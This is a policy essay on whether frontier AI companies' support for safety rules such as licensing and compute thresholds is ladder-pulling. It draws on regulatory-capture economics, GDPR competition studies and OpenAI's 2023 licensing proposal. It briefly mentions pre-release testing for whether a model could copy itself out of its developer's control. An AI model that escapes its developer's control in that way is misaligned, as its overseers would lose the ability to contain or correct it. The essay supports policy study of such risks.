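# Incumbent-backed AI safety rules and the charge of pulling up the ladder

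## What the accusation claims and how to test it

Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked governments to regulate that work. Critics accuse them of ladder-pulling, which means backing rules that hinder later entrants more than the companies already in the market. Supporters answer that such rules set a minimum level of safety that competition would otherwise erode.

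The accused companies are incumbents, developers already at or near the front of the market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Followers are developers whose models trail the best ones by months, and they usually reach a given capability more cheaply. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers often use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a certain amount of training compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A revenue threshold is based on a company's annual sales instead.

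A safety floor is the minimum safety practice that a law enforces on every covered developer, even those that would prefer to do less. The argument for it is that testing a model for dangerous abilities costs money and delays its release, so a careful developer can lose customers to a careless one, and both then have a reason to cut back. A law that binds both removes that reason. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also gives reasons to start with the frontier, since new and dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear there first and so few firms work there that a government can monitor them.

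Dickinson (2026) takes the opposing view in *Law Proofing the Future*. He draws on half a century of economics to argue that a rule written for one technology brings large gains to a few organised companies and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so the companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to general law on fraud, injury and contract, which nobody wrote with a particular company in mind.

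### Why a company might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He asked why an industry with political power would seek rules instead of cash. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. His answer was that every new refiner would claim a share of a cash subsidy, whereas a quota or a licence can keep newcomers out. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

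Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He tested the theory on the dates at which American states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to dentists, expecting large and urban occupations to win licences earlier. More than half of his estimates could not be distinguished from chance, and he called the results "not robust". One of his findings also conflicts with the usual view that big firms use regulation against smaller rivals. He found that small firms have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their sales. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries received import rights worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Lawmakers who exempt small AI companies are acting much as Stigler would have expected.

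Economists now call the general phenomenon regulatory capture, meaning that rules serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. (Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observed that a company does better to raise its rivals' costs than to drive them out by cutting prices. Cutting prices means losing money first, and a large company loses it faster than a small one. A rival with higher costs cuts output at once, which leaves room for a higher price. The paper's example of a cheap way to raise rivals' costs was a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

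*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that a rule is profitable for a firm if it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to an incumbent's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3. The incumbent gains $2 on every unit it sells, even though it must also comply with the rule. The size of the price rise depends on how much the rule raises the cost of the least profitable units on the market. If customers readily stop buying when prices rise, the gain shrinks or disappears.

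Incumbents base their prices on the cost of producing one more unit, so a yearly bill that stays the same at any output may not change those prices. A potential entrant considers its average cost, including the bill, when deciding whether to enter, which is why critics of AI rules talk mostly about entry. Most of the older theory concerned costs that vary with output, but Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* works out the range of fixed costs over which raising them is profitable.

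Rules also need public support, and the economist Bruce Yandle described how businesses that profit from a rule can rely on moral campaigners to supply it. His example was the ban on Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Lord's day was wrong, and they supplied the public argument for it. Bootleggers welcomed it because the legal shops closed and left them the customers. A politician could please both groups with one rule, and Yandle concluded that such alliances produce more regulation than either group would get alone. Critics of AI safety laws cast researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the incumbents as the bootleggers. The analogy explains how a law might pass, but not whether the fears behind it are justified.

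### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Much of the accusation rests on fixed compliance costs, which hardly vary with a firm's size. For example, a hypothetical law might cost every covered developer $10 million a year for staff, audits and paperwork, but exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | The same, with the exemption |
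|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The ladder-pulling charge is most plausible without the exemption, when the smallest firm gives up 20% of its revenue and the largest gives up 0.02%. Few young companies could survive a 20% loss, while a 0.02% loss would have almost no effect on an incumbent.

The exemption removes the burden on small firms but creates a sudden cost at the threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $500 million in revenue owes $10 million a year. If it keeps ten cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to earn that back, so it has some reason to stay below $500 million. A firm just above the threshold also pays 2% of its revenue, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion incumbent pays. With an exemption, the accusation therefore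 applies only to mid-sized challengers, and for them the burden is a nuisance but probably not a barrier.

The table simplifies how real laws work. Some costs rise with the number of models a company releases, and these fall more evenly across companies. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a start-up funded by investors can afford. For a developer about to spend $1 billion on a single training run, the $10 million would equal 1% of the cost of that run. Ball notes that a compute threshold set at today's frontier comes to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper, a problem on which the designers of thresholds have disagreed.

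### Capture can also mean weaker rules

Incumbents can also profit from politics by weakening the rules that bind them. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this corrosive capture and judge it probably much more common today than the older kind of capture, in which incumbents seek barriers to entry. Part of their reason is that health, safety and environmental rules now apply across whole economies, and companies mostly try to resist them.

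An incumbent that wants to pull up the ladder needs the rule to cover the companies behind it, so it will ask for low thresholds, few exemptions and perhaps a licensing requirement, and it will favour duties it already performs. An incumbent that wants weaker regulation will ask for high thresholds, generous exemptions, late starting dates or no law at all. So when an incumbent asks lawmakers to spare small companies, it is acting against its supposed interest in shutting them out, though it may still be trying to keep its own duties light. A company can also have both motives and back a mild law to head off a severe one.

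The best evidence on which kind the specialists fear comes from a small interview study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve, what industry wanted, and which methods of influence in a prepared table mattered most in AI policy.

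Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three brought up the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it applied. One thought that regulatory barriers were not yet a goal because developers still had to turn their products into a business, an objection that weakens as their sales grow. Another thought the argument made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that already keeps most rivals out. A former congressional staffer came closer to describing ladder-pulling, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing new while their competitors have to meet the same standard.

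A law that copies the incumbents' existing practice fits Salop and Scheffman's account of a mandatory standard that is cheap for incumbents to meet, but it also looks like a safety floor. To tell the two apart, one has to know whether the practice prevents harm and whether the competitors bound by the law could cause that harm.

Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which remedies they consider, came up as a method of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, or ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviews mentioned influence over academic research, largely through funding, and nine mentioned the selective release or withholding of information that governments lack. Officials' deference to technical or celebrity status came up in seven, as did influence through the media. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American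 AI policy.

The study's seventeen interviews, with experts chosen partly for convenience, cannot show how often any of this happens, and at the time no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The study is best read as a list of methods to look for. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has since compiled a larger list from news coverage of global AI events, with 27 patterns according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Such lists don't show whether a particular method changed a particular rule. On that question, Wei and colleagues usefully note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so press releases are weak evidence of what a company wants, and proposed amendments and letters to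 legislators are better.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people see capture everywhere but seldom prove it. They ask an accuser to first offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended this shift and pursued it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

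Under this standard, a benefit to industry proves very little, because every regulation moves money around and so produces some winners. One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is close to the AI case. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust rule once they had paid to comply with it, and he inferred that they valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule would look the same from outside. Moss and Carpenter also describe how writers long blamed incumbent radio stations for the American government's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927. A search of the record found essentially no evidence of improper influence, and every major interest group, including listeners, had wanted the same decision.

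New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition behind this standard "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is, and probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real capture. Failing to prove ladder-pulling is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen, and even weaker where the lobbying took place in private.

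They also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if a rule's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the losses from capture, and strong if they fall short. Suppose a safety law prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, costs $40 million to obey, and loses the public another $30 million by keeping some competitors out. The public is still $30 million better off with the law, so the sensible response is to mend it. If the loss from missing competitors were $70 million, the law would leave the public $10 million worse off, and it would be better to have no law or a different one.

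This is why a self-interested motive does not show that a rule is bad. When the law makes every dairy pasteurise its milk, dairies that already do so gain, and so do the people who drink the milk. Salop and colleagues make the general point that a regulation can raise both consumers' welfare and some producers' profits. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American rules that require proof of a new drug's safety weigh more on small innovators than on established companies, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer, led many small banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that such rules may still be worth having. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, but intent alone is never enough. A rule written by sincere people could also keep followers out and make nobody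 safer.

Motive is still useful because it suggests which clauses to read closely. Salop and colleagues also offer a quick way to dismiss a bad accusation. If a rule could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and bring its backers extra profit, the accusation of profit-seeking fails, though the rule may still be unwise. For any particular law, the dispute depends on four questions.

1. Who is covered? A rule that reaches only incumbents cannot hold back followers, at least until the followers grow into it.
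2. What does it cost them? The figure that matters is the cost beyond what a company already spends on safety, set against its size.
3. Who backed which wording? Support for "regulation" says little. A request to lower a threshold, strike out an exemption or soften a duty shows which way a company was pushing.
4. What happened to entry and to safety practice? Economists have been able to measure the first for the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. For AI laws it is harder, because they are young and because a start-up that never opened leaves no record. Safety practice has its own trap: a company that published its safety policy before the law required one might have gone on publishing it anyway.

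## The GDPR and the measured effect of compliance costs on competition

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Economists can measure its effect on competition because outsiders can see which companies a website works with and which apps a store offers.

Incumbents did not want the GDPR, so if it strengthened Google and Facebook, that was a side effect. American technology companies and their trade associations lobbied to soften the draft while the European Parliament debated it, and privacy groups lobbied to keep it strict. Campaigners showed in 2013 that members of the Parliament had copied passages from papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce into their proposed amendments. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, urged other countries to adopt similar rules, but by then his company had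 already paid to comply.

### Fixed duties and shared liability

Under the GDPR a firm must audit how it handles personal data, secure the data and report breaches. It must also let people see, correct, erase and move their data. Many firms need a data protection officer, and most need legal advice. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Of these, 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the survey may understate the burden.

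The GDPR also raised the maximum fine for a privacy violation, which before 2018 ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country. The new maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 million in revenue, the maximum is twice its annual revenue, while for one with €100 billion it is 4%. Regulators can and do fine small firms far less, but a cautious small firm still has to consider the maximum.

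Websites passed some of this pressure on to their suppliers. Most sites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly liable for what a vendor does with its visitors' data. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, explain that a site can reduce its risk by dropping vendors whose practices it cannot judge, and that large vendors look safer because they can afford to fight legal challenges. Google also had a direct relationship with most internet users, so it could ask them for consent that covered many of its products at once. Sites may also have dropped small vendors because their products were worse.

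### Concentration among web vendors

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors appeared on more than 27,000 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They scanned the sites through a connection that appeared to be in France, once just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline.

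They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten firms of equal size score 1,000.

| Market | HHI before the deadline | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
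| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the first week's rise in concentration. Without them, the overall index falls by 6.2%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Both companies still lost customers. Google Analytics fell from 78.3% of sites to 72.0%, and Facebook from 49.8% to 45.0%, but their market shares rose because smaller vendors lost even more.

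The 17% figure is for a single week, and by December the rise had disappeared everywhere except in advertising and a few small categories. But the index understates Google's weight, because it counts each Google product as a separate vendor. Google's products together rose from 28.8% to 31.9% of all the links between sites and vendors. If Google were counted as one company, that change alone would add about 188 points to the index. American merger authorities begin to scrutinise a merger when it adds around 100.

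Nobody knows how much of the rebound was real. Vendor use had been growing for years, including by about 6% in the year before the deadline, so ordinary growth could hide a lasting effect. Weak enforcement probably also contributed to the rebound. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million, and 21 of 30 national authorities reported that they lacked the resources they needed. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, since the GDPR also covers foreign sites that target EU residents. They therefore trust their one-week estimates most, because those leave the least time for other factors to affect the results.

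Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, which gave them a full year of data before the deadline. They had no control group either, but they checked piracy websites, which have little reason to obey privacy law, and found no significant change. Their results are in the same direction but much smaller. Their index rose by 1.68%, and Google's overall share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. Google gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost 1.1 points in video and audio players.

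Johnson and colleagues' data imply a rise of 3.1 points in Google's share, about ten times the rise Peukert and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably arises because the Peukert study relied on scans from servers in California, and about 62% of its sites were outside the EU and served audiences outside it, so the law did not apply to those sites. A French visitor to a popular European site would have seen a larger change.

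Later work disputes whether concentration rose. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares EU publishers with publishers elsewhere and estimates that the law reduced trackers, the software that follows visitors, to 14.79% below what they would otherwise have been. It estimates that the reduction fell on providers with a high market share and barely affected small ones, so concentration did not increase. The earlier studies had no such comparison group, but Peukert and colleagues found that sites with no legal duty to comply also cut back for a time, so the comparison is imperfect. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little change in tracking across apps in the UK's Google Play store, where Google and Facebook remained dominant. A recent summary of the literature in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) says only that the law may have increased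 concentration.

The GDPR also created business for newcomers. Websites needed software to ask visitors for consent, and before the law Iubenda served more than 40% of the mostly Italian sites that already used it. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes how new competitors such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly eroded that lead. Google entered the market in 2020 and has since become the second-largest supplier worldwide, with a 16.1% share.

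Evidence on the websites themselves is more mixed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates the law's effect on traffic at 5,790 sites and finds small sites more vulnerable, which is consistent with pressure toward concentration. But Goldberg points out in *Balancing Act* that a site recording fewer visits may have lost visitors, or may only have lost the ability to record them, since privacy laws are meant to limit tracking.

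### Apps and start-ups

The largest effects come from the app market. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number on offer fell by almost a million, or about a third, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The rate of new app launches fell by 47.2% and stayed lower. Developers launched about 200,000 apps a quarter before the GDPR and about 60,000 a quarter in 2020.

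The departing apps had only about 3.3% of total usage, so users lost little when they disappeared. The apps that never appeared are a bigger worry. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%, almost as much as entry overall. If developers could predict success, the law would have discouraged only the apps that nobody was going to use, so Janßen and colleagues infer that success is hard to predict and that the law prevented many good apps along with the bad ones. Using a model, they estimate the long-run loss at 32% of consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay. The estimate rests on the assumption that the missing apps were a random selection, and it leaves out any gains in privacy.

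Janßen and colleagues cannot be sure that the GDPR caused all of the app exits and the fall in entry. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left Google's store. For apps from six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the GDPR affected every part of the world, but another cause could have produced the same pattern. Entry had started to fall before May 2018, which could reflect developers anticipating the GDPR or a maturing market. Two facts favour the GDPR as the explanation. Entry also fell on Apple's store, so Google's own clean-ups cannot fully explain the decline, and apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely as other apps to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%).

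Venture investment allows a cleaner comparison, because investors back firms on both sides of the Atlantic. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that in the short run after the GDPR took effect, EU technology ventures attracted fewer deals than their American counterparts, with larger effects on newer and data-related firms. The study may overstate the total loss, because an investor who chose a firm in Boston over one in Berlin would lower the EU count and raise the American one. It is therefore better evidence of where new companies get funded than of how many exist worldwide.

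### Two laws that incumbents did want

Big technology companies fought the GDPR, so it cannot show what happens when incumbents support a rule. Two American laws come closer.

Philip Morris, which sold about half of American cigarettes, backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, as did major public health groups. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. The act put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), limited advertising and generally required FDA authorisation for products that came to market after 15 February 2007. Limits on advertising and new products protect the leading brand, as the rivals said at the time. Philip Morris also wanted regulation to repair its public image, gain legitimacy and improve its position in lawsuits, according to a 2005 study of its internal documents by the tobacco researchers Patricia McDaniel and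 Ruth Malone.

Meatpacking is a weaker example of pulling up the ladder than critics of regulation usually suppose. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big Chicago packers favoured federal inspection, in part because it burdened their small competitors. But the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 applied only to plants that sold across state lines or abroad, and slaughterhouses that sold only within their own state were exempt for another six decades. The packers also fought the first version of the bill, which would have made them pay for the inspectors and print dates on their cans. Congress dropped both requirements, and taxpayers paid for the inspections. This looks more like incumbents weakening a rule than using it to keep out competitors. The economist Gary Libecap traced an earlier inspection law, passed in 1891, partly to local slaughterhouses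 and cattle raisers who felt threatened by the rise of the Chicago packers.

The tobacco act made entry depend on an official's permission, while the meat act left small local firms alone. That difference is better evidence of the likely effect on competition than large companies' support for both acts.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR applies to almost any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, however small, while frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53 apply to a handful of developers. The collapse in app entry is therefore the GDPR finding least applicable to frontier AI laws. Many app developers were tiny and had to comply with the GDPR from their first day, whereas a new AI company usually starts out below these laws' thresholds.

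The GDPR also limited what firms could sell. Research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that advertising prices fall by about half when the advertiser cannot identify the visitor, so vendors, websites and apps stood to lose revenue on top of their compliance costs. Requiring an AI developer to publish a safety plan or report an incident does not change its product or prices. A rule that delayed or blocked a model's release would affect them, so the GDPR and the tobacco act are closer precedents for that kind of rule.

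Some AI laws might push customers towards large developers, much as the GDPR pushed websites towards Google. Websites favoured Google partly because they shared liability for what their vendors did. A law that binds only the developers of AI models gives customers no such reason to avoid small developers. If a law instead made businesses liable for the models they buy, cautious buyers would probably choose the best-known developers, and small developers could lose customers even if the law exempted them from every duty.

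Vague duties and large fines in AI rules are likely to have effects similar to the GDPR's. Websites cut vendors at the GDPR deadline even though no regulator was ready to enforce the law. Sites with few EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because a site that earned little in the EU still risked a fine set as a percentage of its worldwide revenue. A follower with few customers in a state or country could withdraw its model there for the same reason, while an incumbent with many customers would stay and comply. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by stating duties precisely and either basing fines on local sales or setting them at a modest fixed sum.

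Exemptions may also protect small firms less than they seem to. Peukert and colleagues found that EU websites with EU audiences cut their third-party connections by 7.6% right after the GDPR deadline, and that sites with no legal duty to comply still cut theirs by 2.2%. Some global companies find one version of a product cheaper than two, and others expect similar laws at home. Exempt AI developers might adopt the incumbents' safety practices for the same reasons, or because customers ask for them. However, the websites that the GDPR didn't cover had more third-party connections within six months than they had before the deadline.

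## OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing frontier AI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He was answering Senator John Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses which rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Under Altman's proposal, a model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. The American tobacco act of 2009 similarly required companies to get official permission before selling most new products.

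Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to adjust it as training became more efficient. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Under his proposal, start-ups, researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would face lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of 2023. By that standard, OpenAI could have released GPT-4, its best model at the time, without a licence.

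The strictest proposal came from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, who wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release and an agency that could recall products afterwards. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. According to the law firm Pillsbury, at least four senators from both parties supported creating one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon took a position similar to Altman's.

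Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict releases. They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be allowed to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome.

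This exemption counts against the simplest form of the ladder-pulling charge, but a company would still need a license once it built a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's best. How much this mattered would depend on the threshold, and OpenAI gave no number for it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked out the options in more detail that July. Four of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. The paper described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would let a developer release a model widely once it had shown that the model met safety standards, much as drug companies must. A developer would need a development licence before training a model, and might first have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks of the planned training run. The group thought licences made sense only for the most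 dangerous AI activities, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

They also warned that regulators who know less than the industry are easier to capture, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulators are experts. Critics would soon raise both concerns. To reduce these risks, they suggested subsidizing smaller developers, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and making former regulators wait before working for companies they had overseen.

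### The critics of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had given Anderljung's group feedback on its ideas. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) replied that a general-purpose model, like a general-purpose computer, cannot be made impossible to misuse. He argued that a regulator that insists on safe models can therefore only restrict access to them, by making developers offer a limited service such as ChatGPT. He expected that licensed companies would keep full access to the most powerful technology in the world, giving everyone else a reason to steal it or to gain control of the licensing board. Howard would instead regulate risky uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

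The weakest step in his argument is the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues had already pointed out that developers use their models internally and give them to outside testers before release, and that models can be stolen. Harm could therefore start before a model was released to the public.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) doubted that licensing would work at all. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that malicious developers would not apply. Governments could watch data centres for large training runs, but training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell by a factor of 44. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost of training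 Falcon, one of the best open models of the day, at under $1 million. (Their inputs, 384 chips for 60 days at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, give $0.8 million to $2.3 million, but large buyers usually pay less.) They thought that licensing only the most powerful models would help for a few years at most.

Their other objection was that licensing would leave state-of-the-art AI to a handful of companies, so that thousands of products would share one model's security flaws. An unenforceable rule would keep no one out, but this objection and the claim that nobody could enforce the licence can both be true if the rule binds only some people. A start-up with investors and American customers would have to obey it, while a criminal group or a foreign government might not, so licensing would reduce competition without removing the worst risks. But if only a few data centres can train the most capable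 models, a government could enforce the rule for a while, and supporters of licensing would say that a few years of enforcement are worth having.

By autumn the critics had turned from the policy to the motives behind it. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Most people who make the accusation now mean Ng and LeCun's version of it.

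An interview and a social media post are weak evidence of what three chief executives intended. The accusers also had commercial interests. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models and would have lost from restrictions on open releases, and Ng invested in start-ups that build on other companies' models. Having a commercial interest doesn't make either Altman or his accusers wrong.

### Lobbying for lighter rules in Brussels

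While Altman was publicly calling for regulation, European Commission records showed that OpenAI had asked for less of it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act in September 2022. The company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also wanted officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to AI systems whose text or images could pass as human work.

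The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out that amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed a shorter list of duties on the makers of "foundation models", a category OpenAI said it supported. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that the company "got what they asked for". Her remark may overstate OpenAI's influence, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction.

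This is evidence of an effort to weaken the rules. The changes would have reduced the obligations of every maker of general-purpose models, including those trying to catch up with OpenAI, so they were a poor way to keep competitors out. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, which are often smaller than the developers. This would have shifted compliance costs to the developers' customers rather than their competitors.

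OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had changed a great deal since. Its requests in Brussels and Washington were compatible, because it wanted light rules for the products it was selling and strict rules for systems that nobody had built yet. This position suited the company, but someone who sincerely feared only the later systems would also have taken it.

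### Permission and disclosure as barriers to entry

Under licensing or pre-approval, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. Under a transparency-only rule, it must publish information and report incidents but can release the model without waiting for approval. The two differ as barriers to entry in five ways.

The first is waiting time. If an agency takes four months to review a model that will be competitive for a year, the developer loses a third of the model's useful life. An incumbent can keep selling its previous model during the review, but a company with its first product has nothing to sell. A developer under a transparency-only rule can publish its documents and release the model on the same day.

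Licensing also gives officials discretion, because deciding whether a model is safe enough takes more judgement than checking whether a company has published a safety plan. Reason (2023) published the usual objection that large companies can spend heavily on dealing with the agency and can influence what it requires. An established developer also learns from each application what the officials want to see.

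Investors then have to account for the chance of refusal. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and will earn $150 million if the developer can release it. Without an approval requirement, the expected profit is $50 million. If the chance of approval is 80%, the expected profit falls to $20 million, and at 60% it becomes a $10 million loss. An incumbent can spread this risk over many models, but a start-up with one model cannot. A development licence would resolve some of this uncertainty before anyone spent the $100 million, but a newcomer would have to win approval with no finished model to show.

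Both kinds of rule also impose fixed costs. A licence usually costs more, because the applicant must produce enough evidence to satisfy an official and may have to do so again for each new model. The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would help small developers pay for this, but would not shorten the wait for a decision or make the outcome more predictable.

Licensing would most restrict open-weight releases, in which anyone can download the trained model. The agency Altman proposed could revoke a licence, but it could not recall files that thousands of people had copied. The safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for risky models, such as checking customers' identities and restricting fine-tuning, work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. A cautious agency would therefore demand more evidence before allowing an open release, or refuse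 it. Under a transparency-only rule, the developer could publish the documents and the weights together.

Lawmakers could lower most of these barriers with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a high threshold for requiring a license. Approval might even help an unknown company whose customers trust the agency more than the brand. Still, incumbents stand to gain far more from licensing than from a disclosure rule, so critics had good reason to scrutinize Altman's proposal more closely than a request for published safety reports.

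### The safety case for permission

A rule that only requires disclosure cannot stop a dangerous release. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the developer could publish that result and release the model the next day. Competition might push it to do so, and if the weights were public, no fine could undo the release.

Anderljung and colleagues argued for prevention because penalties come after the fact, which is too late for some harms. They noted that governments already require permission for air travel, drug manufacture, power generation and banking. Requiring permission before development is less common, but American inventors need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and laboratories must register with the government before they work with certain dangerous biological agents.

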